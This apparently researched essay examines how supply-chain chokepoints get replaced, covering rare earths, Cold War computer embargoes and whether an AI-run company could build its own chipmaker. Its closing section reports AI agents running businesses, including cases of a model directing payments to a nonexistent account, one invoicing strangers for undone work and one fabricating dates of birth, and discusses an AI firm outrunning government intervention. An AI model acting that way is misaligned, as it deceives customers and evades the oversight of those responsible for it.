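Japanese companies responded by serving their customers from inside South Korea. Makioka and Zhang studied four that made chip chemicals and had subsidiaries there. Average sales at the subsidiaries were 56 per cent higher in 2019 to 2021 than in the three years before, while the parent companies' sales fell every year from 2019 to 2021. Four firms are too few to prove that the rule was the cause, as Makioka and Zhang acknowledge. But some production seems to have moved from Japan to South Korea, with Japanese companies keeping part of the business.

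### What Japan bought after 2010

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that occur together in ore and are hard to separate. The light ones include neodymium, the main rare earth in strong magnets. The heavy ones include dysprosium and terbium, which keep those magnets working at high temperatures. Yttrium, which industry counts among the heavy ones, is the most directly relevant to chipmaking. Etching machines carve wafers with plasma, which also erodes the inside of the machine. Flakes from the walls can ruin chips, so toolmakers coat the exposed parts with yttrium compounds.

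In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. China then suspended rare earth exports to Japan for about two months. Japan was buying about 90 per cent of its rare earths from China. Its trade ministry put together a package of just over $1 billion to reduce that dependence, according to The New York Times' *How Japan built a rare-earth supply chain without China*. The official in charge recalled that critics thought he was asking for too much.

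The most important investment was in Lynas, an Australian company that mines rare earths in Australia and separates them in Malaysia. The trading house Sojitz and the state agency JOGMEC lent it money in 2011 in return for supplies of light rare earths. Lynas then nearly failed, and a commercial bank might well have given up on it. According to Quartz, the lenders eased the terms in 2016 to keep it in business, and changed them again in 2019 to secure priority supply until 2038.

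China's share of Japan's rare earth imports had fallen to 58 per cent by 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026). The fall was mostly in light rare earths, because Lynas's ore contains little of the heavy ones. Japan was slower to invest in heavy rare earths. Through a joint venture formed in 2020, JOGMEC put millions of dollars into Lofdal, a Namibian deposit rich in them, according to Quartz. In 2023 JOGMEC and Sojitz planned to invest another A$200 million (about $135 million) in Lynas, this time to secure heavy rare earths, according to SMM's *Japan's First Investment in Heavy Rare Earth Mines to Reduce Dependence* (2023). The first dysprosium and terbium from Lynas reached Japan in October 2025, fifteen years after the Senkaku dispute. The consultancy CRU estimates that China still has about 99 per cent of the world's capacity for separating heavy rare earths.

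### China's controls since April 2025

In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began to require a licence for each export of seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. The resulting shortages led Ford to close a car plant in Chicago for a week that May for lack of magnets, and Suzuki to suspend production of one model in Japan. In October 2025 China announced controls on five more elements and extended its rules to some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules apply to chips made in Taiwan. It suspended the October measures a month later, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi.

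Japan got little benefit from that truce. In November 2025 its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could draw in Japanese forces, and on 6 January 2026 China tightened its controls on exports to Japan of goods with military uses. By July, Chinese trade data showed no exports of dysprosium or terbium to Japan since January, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Japanese customs figures suggest that a little dysprosium arrived in March and April. But Japan's total imports of dysprosium raw material fell by 82 per cent in the first half of the year, to 13 tonnes, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026), which cites the Japanese newspaper Nikkei.

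Yttrium is the most extreme case. China shipped 887 tonnes of yttrium oxide to Japan in the first nine months of 2025 and 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026, as 王 (2026) reports in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, an article for the Chinese news site Guancha. Japan got some from other countries, but its total imports fell by about 70 per cent. In November a tonne cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese company that makes coating materials for chipmaking equipment, opened a sales office in China in April, but by August it had too little yttrium to export anything there. Two North American coating companies had already paused some production in February.

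The shortage does not yet seem to have stopped any chip factory. The memory maker Kioxia said in November that its production had not suffered. Yttrium passes through several stages between a trader and a chip factory, and companies at each stage hold stocks. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Japan could run short within months, but Japan's trade minister denied this. Japan keeps the size of its stockpile secret, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

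As of early December 2026, the October 2025 measures remain on hold. On 9 November, China extended their suspension, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, though the ban still applies to military users. The licence rules of April 2025 are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The extra controls on Japan also remain in force, and China's foreign ministry says they are meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization", according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*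 (2026).

### What makes an input replaceable

Secret recipes are an obstacle to replacing photoresist, but chemists have known for decades how to separate yttrium from other rare earths. A plant dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with an organic liquid that takes up some of the elements slightly more readily than others. It repeats this step hundreds of times because neighbouring elements behave almost identically. The Belgian company Solvay has long used this method at a plant in France. The recipe for purifying hydrogen fluoride was also fairly well known. A known recipe may be necessary for quick replacement, but yttrium shows that it is not enough.

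The number of existing makers probably matters more. South Korea already had companies that handled hydrogen fluoride, and it could buy some from companies in Taiwan and the United States while those at home expanded. Goodman and colleagues counted fewer than five Japanese firms that made EUV resist or might start to, and there were few alternatives elsewhere. Almost no one outside China was separating heavy rare earths on a commercial scale.

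Customer testing slows down photoresist most. A chipmaker asks for samples, picks the most promising and sends them back for refinement, which takes weeks or months. Proving that the supplier can make the resist consistently in bulk takes several more months. Changing supplier means starting again, even if the new resist has nominally the same formula. These delays are also why Taipei Times (2019) and others were too optimistic, at least about photoresist, in reporting that Japan's curbs could erode its dominance. Yttrium oxide should be much easier to approve, since a buyer can largely judge it by its purity.

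The main obstacle for yttrium is its small market. The US Geological Survey estimates that the ore mined worldwide in 2025 contained 10,000 to 15,000 tonnes of yttrium oxide. At the Chinese price, all of it would be worth between $91 million and $137 million, less than half of what South Korea alone paid Japan for photoresist in 2018. No company would build a separation industry for a market that small. A company that tried would also have to mine and separate all the other elements in the ore, and find buyers for them in competition with China.

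### Whether a cut-off pays for its own replacement

Goodman and colleagues predicted in 2019 that Japan's rule would give South Korean chipmakers a reason to drop Japanese suppliers. More generally, a government that uses a chokepoint gives others a financial reason to remove it, because its restrictions raise the price that a rival supplier can charge. Hydrogen fluoride fits this claim well. The Japanese producer Stella Chemifa's operating profit fell by 88 per cent in one quarter of 2019, according to Asia Economy's *Japan Grants Additional Permission for Hydrogen Fluoride Exports... What's Behind It?*, and Japan never recovered its old share of the market.

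Yttrium appears to fit even better. The 887 tonnes that Japan bought from China in nine months of 2025 would cost about $8 million at the Chinese price and $1 billion at the European one. Few people are trading at the European price, so the second figure is too high. But according to *中國稀土管制致釺價暴漲174倍 日本供應鏈急尋解方* (吳, 2026), Shin-Etsu plans to spend at least 35 billion yen on a Japanese refinery for yttrium and 15 other rare earths. A billion dollars would pay for that several times over.

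But China can take this reward away by resuming normal exports. The price outside China would then fall back towards $9,000 a tonne, and a refinery that relied on the high price would lose money. Something similar happened after 2010, when prices soared and then collapsed. Lynas needed rescuing, and Molycorp, which had reopened the main American rare earth mine, went bankrupt in 2015. Investors remember this, so a short cut-off followed by cheap supply may do more to protect a chokepoint than to remove it. Japan's easing of the photoresist rule after five months probably had a similar effect, because South Korean chipmakers no longer needed to test rivals' products.

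A restriction can also increase dependence further down the supply chain, because a manufacturer that cannot get the raw material but can still get the finished part may stop making the part and buy it instead. China's exports of rare earth compounds to Japan in August 2026 were 48 per cent lower than a year earlier, but its exports of finished magnets were only 17 per cent lower, according to China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026). Some Japanese carmakers are reportedly considering buying more Chinese motors and magnets.

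The present cut-off is a better test of the claim than the 2010 one because it has lasted much longer. Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia in 2028, and Solvay expects its first shipments of yttrium-bearing material from Brazil that year. A demonstration plant in Colorado delivered its first yttrium oxide to customers in November 2026. If these projects survive a fall in prices, the claim will also hold for heavy rare earths, though over a much longer period. They are more likely to survive if governments guarantee a minimum price or keep lending through bad years, as Japan did for Lynas.

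A cut-off aimed at one company would give suppliers far less incentive to expand than either of these disputes did. Soulbrain could expand expecting to sell to Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the world's largest chipmakers, and Lynas had the whole Japanese magnet industry as a potential customer. An AI company with a single fab, such as Terafab, would buy too little of most chemicals to justify building a plant to supply it, so it would have to find an existing supplier still willing to sell or rely on its stockpile. How long a stockpile would last depends on the material. Yttrium oxide is a stable powder that costs about $9 a kilogram at Chinese prices, so a company could store enough for many years. But photoresist spoils within six months, so a fab that lost its supply would run out of resist long before its etching machines needed new coatings.

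## Cold War embargoes on East Germany and India

South Korea and Japan each had to replace a handful of materials and could buy nearly everything else. During the Cold War, Western governments withheld computers, chips and chipmaking machines from the whole Soviet bloc, and East Germany tried to make all three itself. India faced looser restrictions. When the United States refused to sell it a top supercomputer, India bought ordinary processors on the open market and linked them together.

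### The embargo list

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, ran the Western embargo from Paris between 1949 and 1994. Its members, mostly NATO countries and Japan, kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and lets each state decide for itself which sales to allow, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*.

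Until the mid-1980s the controls covered nearly every computer bound for a communist country. In January 1985 the United States stopped controlling the first personal computers, because factories around the world were making millions of them. *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the US government (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), judged the controls on the most powerful computers "effective beyond reasonable expectations". It found few cases in which a country of concern had secretly obtained and used one. Only a few such machines existed, and their makers' engineers had to install and maintain them. Chips and blueprints were much easier to smuggle.

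### East Germany's chip programme

In 1977 East Germany's ruling party learned that the country was up to nine years behind the world's best in microelectronics, according to *GDR 1 megabit memory chip* (Marotz, 2021). East Germany earned much of its foreign income from machinery, which increasingly needed electronic controls. The party put billions of marks into research and turned to industrial espionage.

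Over the next decade East Germany built up most of the supply chain. A group of state firms based in Erfurt made processors, a research centre in Dresden developed memory chips, Carl Zeiss Jena built chipmaking equipment, and Robotron built computers. This supply chain was more complete than what SpaceX plans for Terafab. Between 1986 and 1990 microelectronics received about 7 per cent of all East German industrial investment, according to the Wikipedia article *Kombinat Mikroelektronik Erfurt*.

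Many of the results were copies of American products.

| Product | East German version | Western original | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit processor | U880, 1980 | Zilog Z80, 1976 | 4 years |
| 16-bit processor | U8000, 1984 | Zilog Z8000, 1979 | 5 years |
| 32-bit minicomputer | Robotron K 1840, 1988 | DEC VAX-11/780, 1977 | 11 years |
| 1-megabit memory chip | U61000, samples in 1988 | Mass production from about 1986 | At least 2 years |

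The memory chip was the programme's showpiece. The government ordered it in 1986, and on 12 September 1988 its developers presented a sample to the country's leader, Erich Honecker. According to the Heinz Nixdorf MuseumsForum's *Speicherbaustein U61000C* (2024), staff had swapped the original for a similar chip shortly before the ceremony, and one of them still has the original. The chip was real, though, and the first of its capacity in the Eastern bloc.

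The gap in memory chips had nominally shrunk to two years, but the Dresden centre made the U61000 only in small quantities, while Japanese firms such as Toshiba made 1-megabit chips by the million. In July 1989, ten months after the ceremony, the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that IBM was starting to make 4-megabit chips at Sindelfingen in West Germany. IBM was using larger wafers to lower the cost of each chip.

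Estimates of East Germany's costs vary widely. Marotz writes that the U61000 would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart. Gerhard Schürer, who ran the State Planning Commission, told the party leadership in October 1989 that the country's microelectronics cost several times the international level and needed subsidies of more than 3 billion marks a year. Part of the difference may come from how the currencies are converted. An often-quoted figure for the previous generation, a 256-kilobit chip, is 534 East German marks, against a world price of 4 or 5 West German marks. The ratio is more than 100 if the two marks are treated as equal, but between 24 and 30 at the rate East German planners used by then, about 4.4 of their marks to one West German mark.

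Even the lower ratio is large, and low output probably explains much of it. If costs fall by a fifth each time a firm doubles its total output, as Irwin and Klenow found for memory chips, a producer whose costs are 27 times too high must double its total output nearly 15 times to catch up, to about 28,000 times its output so far. East Germany could sell to other Soviet-bloc countries, but they could not have bought nearly that many chips.

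Accounts also differ on how much the embargo was to blame. Wikipedia lists it alongside the planned economy's general inefficiency and poor cooperation within the Soviet bloc. CoCom's ban on chipmaking equipment certainly mattered. East Germany carried out almost every step of production itself but needed foreign equipment for the hardest ones. Carl Zeiss Jena could supply some of the machines, but the Dresden centre also relied on Western ones that the state had bought through intermediaries.

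*Made in GDR* (Park, 2019) takes a more favourable view and traces today's chip industry around Dresden, known as Silicon Saxony, to the Politburo's 1986 decision. The programme did leave trained engineers behind, and Siemens and AMD built fabs in the city in the 1990s, but only after the embargo had ended and East Germany, which had paid for the programme, no longer existed.

East Germany's electronics industry grew by almost 13 per cent a year in the 1980s, and its engineers made working chips at every stage. An AI company that brought its whole supply chain in-house might do as well and still fall further behind its rivals each year, because they could learn from the world market.

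### India's PARAM

In the late 1980s India asked to buy a supercomputer from the American company Cray, and the US government refused because India might use it for military purposes. Down To Earth's *Giga-hit or mega-flop?* (2015) names the model as the Y-MP, while other accounts name the older X-MP. However, Goodman and colleagues report that India's weather bureau had an X-MP from 1986, under safeguards that kept the country's other scientists from using it.

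Safeguards of this kind could include round-the-clock surveillance, limits on who could enter, and software that recorded what the computer did. They let the supplier's government monitor how the computer was used, much as a cloud provider can monitor its customers today. Indian researchers disliked the restrictions as much as the price.

The government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in 1988. It had three years and 375 million rupees to build a computer that could do a billion calculations a second. Its head, Vijay Bhatkar, promised the prime minister that the whole effort, including the new institution, would cost less than a Cray, according to The Better India.

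India had no factory that could make suitable processors, so C-DAC bought transputers, chips from the British firm Inmos. Each transputer had built-in links for exchanging messages with its neighbours, which made it easy to join many together. In the PARAM 8000, completed in 1991, each processor kept part of the problem in its own memory, worked on it, and sent results to the others as needed. C-DAC delivered a 64-processor machine that August. A 256-processor version had a theoretical peak of 1,000 megaflops (millions of floating-point operations per second).

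The larger version sustained only 100 to 200 megaflops because its processors spent much of their time waiting for data. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the frequently repeated claim that PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the X-MP. A single X-MP processor had a peak of more than 200 megaflops, so the larger PARAM had at most about five times the theoretical speed of a one-processor X-MP. It could well have been slower on problems that were hard to split among its processors.

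PARAM was not clearly cheaper either. Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) puts the project at 370 million rupees and 300 years of staff time, against up to 300 million rupees for an advanced Cray. On those figures Bhatkar narrowly missed his promise, but the 370 million also paid for a design that C-DAC could build again. Later models sold for around $350,000, while most Crays cost millions. By 1995 customers in India and five other countries, including Canada, Germany and Russia, had installed more than 30 PARAM machines. A summary by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, says India's own machines also lowered the price of equivalent foreign ones in India.

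Russia is a useful comparison because it did have a chip industry. Since the 1960s, its scientists had built computers with many processors to make up for the weakness of each one. The most powerful model to go into series production, the Elbrus-2 of the mid-1980s, reached 94 megaflops with ten processors. In 1992 India announced a PARAM with 64 American and British processors and a peak of 1,500 megaflops. By then Russian institutes were using the same imported chips, and making processors at home had become a disadvantage for anyone allowed to buy better ones.

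PARAM also made it harder for the United States to monitor Indian supercomputing. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO (then the General Accounting Office), records that India denied American energy officials access when they wanted to test a later model. The X-MP came with monitoring because an American company had supplied the whole machine, but nobody had attached such conditions to the transputers in PARAM.

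### The lowest enforceable limit

American export rules in the 1990s worked much like today's rules for AI chips. A formula gave each computer a score in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and those above a set limit needed an export licence. Goodman and colleagues worked out where such a limit could sensibly be set.

Let U be the score of the most powerful computer that is impossible to control in practice, and F the score of the most powerful one that target countries can build or get elsewhere. The lowest enforceable limit, L, is the larger of the two. Let A be the least computing power needed for some military task that the government wants to prevent. A useful limit T then has to satisfy

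L ≤ T < A

If the licensing threshold is below the computing power that buyers can get without a licence, the rule burdens exporters and makes the government look foolish. If the threshold is above the power needed for the task the government wants to prevent, the rule lets through computers that can do it. Once buyers can get more power than the task needs without a licence, no limit on computers can prevent it.

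U depends on how a computer is sold as much as on its speed. Small machines are easy to move, and old ones change hands without the maker's knowledge. Manufacturers told Goodman and colleagues that they could track between 200 and several thousand units, and dealers made this harder. The worst problem was upgrading. The owner of a two-processor PowerChallenge from Silicon Graphics, which cost $128,000 in 1994, could open the case and add processor boards without telling anyone. The full 18-processor version cost $1.2 million.

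On this basis they put L at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and more than 16,000 by the end of the decade. Many military tasks, including the design of a basic nuclear weapon, already required less computing power than L. Another group of tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS and a third at 10,000, so a limit could still prevent some of them, though not for long.

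India's PARAM supercomputer showed that an embargo could push a country to build its own machines, but mass-market computers did more to weaken the controls. By 1995, ordinary Western office computers outperformed nearly everything that Russia, China and India had built. American officials rated the 1998 PARAM at about 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second), less than a third of what a civilian buyer in India could by then import without a licence.

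### Eight limits in ten years

President Clinton based much of his October 1995 reform on the Stanford study. The table shows the general supercomputer limits before the reform and, after it, the limits for Tier 3, a group that included countries such as China, Russia and India. The figures come mainly from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and the 1999 figures from the Federal Register (1999).

| Date | Licence needed above |
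|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 1999 to January 2000 | 12,300 civilian, 6,500 military |
| 2000 | 20,000 civilian, 12,500 military |
| October 2000 | 28,000 for both |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. In 2004 new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 civilian limit.

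Officials mostly set the limits according to what computers were on the market. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) calls 28,000 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable control level" because computers up to that level were widely available. The government expected an eight-processor, 26,000-MTOPS machine to be common within months. The 190,000 limit similarly matched the score of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

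The 1996 limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers was an exception, since it was well below the lowest limit the study considered enforceable. It depended on exporters knowing who their customers were. Russia reportedly got 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory in breach of the rules, and took two years to agree to move them to a civilian centre. China returned a Sun Microsystems machine that had been found in a military research institute. The US government dropped the distinction between civilian and military buyers in 2000.

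The study's forecasts were fairly accurate. The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) confirmed the study's prediction that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. The follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), found the controls still workable but "much weaker than in the past".

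GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) objected that officials had checked what buyers could already get but had largely neglected what the newly decontrolled computers could be used for. Their report to Congress on the 28,000 limit mentioned only 22 military uses, although an earlier study had found 172 that ran on computers up to that level. An enforceable limit can still permit dangerous uses, and a government that considers only what buyers can already get will miss them.

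### Whether clusters count

GAO's main complaint in 2000 was about clusters, groups of ordinary computers joined by a network. Clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit, so GAO called the whole system ineffective. It pointed to a cluster at a research centre in India.

Goodman and colleagues had considered clusters in 1995 but left them out when they calculated L. They agreed that governments could not control clusters but doubted that MTOPS scores showed how useful clusters were. The networks joining workstations were usually 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside a supercomputer. In one set of tests, many of the tasks gained little from adding machines beyond about 8 or 12.

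Clusters did well when each computer could work alone for a long time, as in drawing the separate parts of an image, but badly at weather forecasting and other problems in which every part of the calculation keeps affecting the rest. Lazou (2000) cites a Japanese supercomputer, the NEC SX-5, that achieved 126.5 of its theoretical 128 gigaflops on one such problem. Matching it with ordinary processors would have taken a system with a theoretical speed of about 1,000 gigaflops. Officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because staff had to do by hand much of what a supercomputer's software did automatically.

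The MTOPS formula did not properly account for memory speed or the links between computers. The government replaced it in 2006 with weighted teraflops, but this also measured calculating speed.

### What carries over to AI chips

Training a large AI model is more like forecasting the weather than drawing images, because the chips have to combine their results after every step. Between three and four of Nvidia's RTX 4090 D, a gaming card that the company adapted in 2023 to stay under the American limit of the time, match one H100 in raw calculation, memory size and memory speed. But each card exchanges data with its neighbours at about 32 gigabytes a second in each direction, against 450 for the H100. Sending the 140 gigabytes that make up a model with 70 billion parameters takes a third of a second over the faster link and more than four seconds over the slower one, and a training run has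 many thousands of steps. Newer training methods exchange data less often, so the disadvantage may shrink.

Running a finished model is closer to drawing an image in parts. If the model fits in the memory of a few chips, a company can run a separate copy on each small group of chips, and the groups barely need to communicate. India's approach therefore works much better for running AI models than for training them. It works less well for the largest models, which must be spread over many chips and need fast links even to produce an answer.

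In the 1990s, export limits applied mainly to finished computers, and C-DAC could buy as many transputers as it liked. Today's rules also cover AI chips and their memory, so a buyer who wants to copy PARAM's approach has to start from much weaker parts, or from chips like Huawei's.

Huawei's chips make it unclear where L lies now. The company's 2026 models have between half and four-fifths of the performance of an H100, which implies a total processing performance of about 8,000 to 13,000. If China's ability to make such chips is enough to set F, a limit below 8,000 is unenforceable. But American law counts a product as available abroad only if buyers can get it in sufficient quantity and comparable quality, and Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. Quantity matters far more for AI than it did for the supercomputers of the 1990s. A weapons laboratory could do a great deal with one powerful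 machine, so a country that could build a few had largely escaped the control. A frontier AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips, so a government can still hold it back by limiting how many it gets.

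## What changes when a company is run by AI

Huawei, ASML and East Germany's chipmakers all had human managers, and none of them could make everything it needed. An AI-run company would have some advantages. It could make a thousand copies of its best AI engineer, and the copies would never retire or leave for a competitor. But as of December 2026, the only businesses AI is known to run are a few small shops, a café and some websites, and most of them lose money.

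### AI-run businesses in 2025 and 2026

One of the earliest AI-run businesses was a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. For about a month in spring 2025, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems, restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the shop lost money. Claudius sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that sell for $15. Employees kept talking it into discounts, which it said it would stop giving but resumed within days.

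The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025), went better. It used newer models with better tools, such as a record of what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business grew to four machines in three cities. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second AI as chief executive helped little, perhaps because it ran on the same model and had the same blind spots. Staff once convinced Claudius that they had elected a colleague chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to step in. The AI agents still "needed a great deal of human support", both to stack shelves and to get them out of trouble with customers.

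In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes how the café's AI manager, Mona, arranged electricity, internet, outdoor seating permits and job advertisements. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. By mid-May it had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports that in November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

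Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune that AI agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker, and that incumbents should fear companies with "no humans in them at all". But *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports that Andon Labs employs the San Francisco shop's staff and guarantees their pay. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna, the shop's AI manager, recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Luna had by then forgotten the lateness policy it had written, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). So people still made the final decision in at least some cases.

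Andon Labs has since tried to remove human help. On 30 November 2026 it gave three leading models five online businesses each, with $1,000 per business, a bank account, a debit card and 77 hours to make a profit. All 15 businesses lost money, and the results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* add up to 12 sales and a total loss of $2,742. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) gives the details for each model.

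| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent little and sold nothing. It turned paying customers away and asked for human help 21 times. Few human founders would have made a profit in 77 hours either, so the losses matter less than the fact that one model found paying customers for several products in three days.

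The losses also leave out the cost of running the models, which can be most of the total cost. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours. They earned nothing, and one invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. The models spent about $360 on transactions, while running them cost about $2,800, nearly nine-tenths of the total. A company with costs like these has a strong reason to seek cheaper compute, even if it isn't worried about losing access.

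Models do better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished a simulated year of running a vending machine with an average of about $15,500. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is harder and probably a better guide to running a chip company, where decisions take months to show results. It gave models $1 million and 500 simulated days to run a software start-up in a changing market. Only three models ever finished with more money than they started with, and a program following fixed rules beat them all. Those results are from June, and developers have released stronger models since.

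### The case for an AI-run chipmaker

None of these businesses is remotely close to making a chip. The case for taking the possibility seriously is about what later systems could do, and it needs four things to be true of an AI-run company:

1. It can hold money and sign contracts.
2. It can do the engineering.
3. It can get the physical work done.
4. It can finish before a government or a supplier stops it.

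If the four were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance of all four would be 24 per cent. But they are not independent. An AI capable of running a leading fab would probably also be good at managing contractors and building quickly, which raises the combined chance. Such an AI would also alarm governments more, making them less likely to leave it alone for long enough.

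### Money and contracts

Andon Labs supplied its AI-run businesses with their bank accounts, signed the San Francisco shop's lease and employs the shop's workers. The AI agents therefore relied on the legal standing of a company with human owners. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system yet has legal personhood, meaning the capacity to own property, sue and be sued in its own name. Wyoming and the Marshall Islands grant legal personhood to decentralised autonomous organisations, which run partly on rules written in software, but not to any AI inside them.

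The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that existing American company law offers a way round this. A founder sets up a limited liability company (LLC) with an operating agreement that requires it to do whatever a given algorithm decides. The founder then withdraws, and the company has no human members but can still own things and sign contracts. It is less clear how long the company could last. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that a model American statute lets an LLC continue without members for 90 days. Another statute allows 180 days or any other period set in the operating agreement, which might let a founder choose a much longer one, though a court might well reject that reading.

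Some lawyers want to create a legal status for AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes "A-corps", artificial legal persons that would give courts a single, lasting party to hold responsible for the actions of many short-lived AI agents. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that legislators can combine differently for different purposes. On that view, a legislature could let an AI-run company sign contracts only if it reported how much compute it owned, which would help oversight.

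*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues against legal personhood for AI because people could use it to avoid responsibility, and because a court can't collect damages from an artificial person that owns nothing. It also points out that AI can take part in commerce without personhood. If so, refusing personhood would do little to stop an AI-run company from buying chips. The company could have human shareholders and a human director who signs whatever the AI recommends, and most countries' laws would treat it like any other company.

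There are also smaller, practical obstacles. In Andon Labs' November test, Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a date of birth for sign-up forms, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to make one up, and GPT-6.2 Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. A company with one cooperative human on its staff would have none of these problems, so a company that can afford a fab could almost certainly hold money and sign contracts.

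### Engineering when wafers take months

The evidence that AI can speed up engineering is stronger than the evidence that it can run a shop. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Google DeepMind had reported a month earlier that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

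The two findings may both be right, since they concern different companies and different measures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, also said in late November that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, which is somewhat at odds with the October report. METR's estimate probably deserves more weight because METR is independent of the company it assessed. The evidence therefore suggests that AI has made one leading developer about twice as fast at work where a computer can often check the answer within minutes or hours.

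Chip design can partly be tested in software. Engineers can simulate a circuit thousands of times before anyone makes it, and OpenAI says its own models sped up work on its Jalapeño chip. Testing a change in manufacturing requires a physical wafer, which takes about three months to become packaged chips at TSMC and about eight months at SMIC. If engineers had to see each result before trying the next change, they would get twelve attempts in three years at TSMC's pace and four or five at SMIC's. Actual progress is faster because fabs run many experiments in parallel, but an AI engineer waits as long for the wafers as a human engineer does.

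A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a share w of a project's time goes on physical steps that AI cannot shorten, and AI does everything else s times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (w + (1 − w) / s)

If physical work takes 60 per cent of a project's time and AI doubles the speed of the rest, the project goes only 1.25 times as fast. Even with an infinitely fast AI, it would go less than 1.7 times as fast. ASML and TSMC took 12 years to get from a 2008 demonstration EUV machine to commercial 5-nanometre production. If half of that time was spent building and testing hardware, faster thinking alone could not have cut the total below six years.

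The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI could also reduce the number of physical steps. The AI Futures Project suggests that better simulations could replace some experiments, automated laboratories could run the rest faster, and AI researchers could learn more from each. EUV machines also depend on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write. The project still expects physical experiments to hold back much of the research, and says the size of AI's effect is a large source of uncertainty in its forecast.

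Much of the knowledge is also hard to acquire. In a 2021 survey that the AI Futures Project cites, seven chip-industry experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck in making chipmaking equipment. SMIC became a serious competitor only after Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, joined it along with a group of engineers. Little of what such people know is written down, so an AI could not learn it all by reading. But if it learned the rest from hired experts or its own mistakes, every copy of it would have that knowledge at once, whereas Terafab has to recruit experienced engineers one by one.

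On this evidence, AI would probably help a newcomer catch up in chip manufacturing. AI systems somewhat better than today's could plausibly cut the time needed from 12 years to seven or eight, but cutting it to one year would require far fewer experiments as well as faster engineers.

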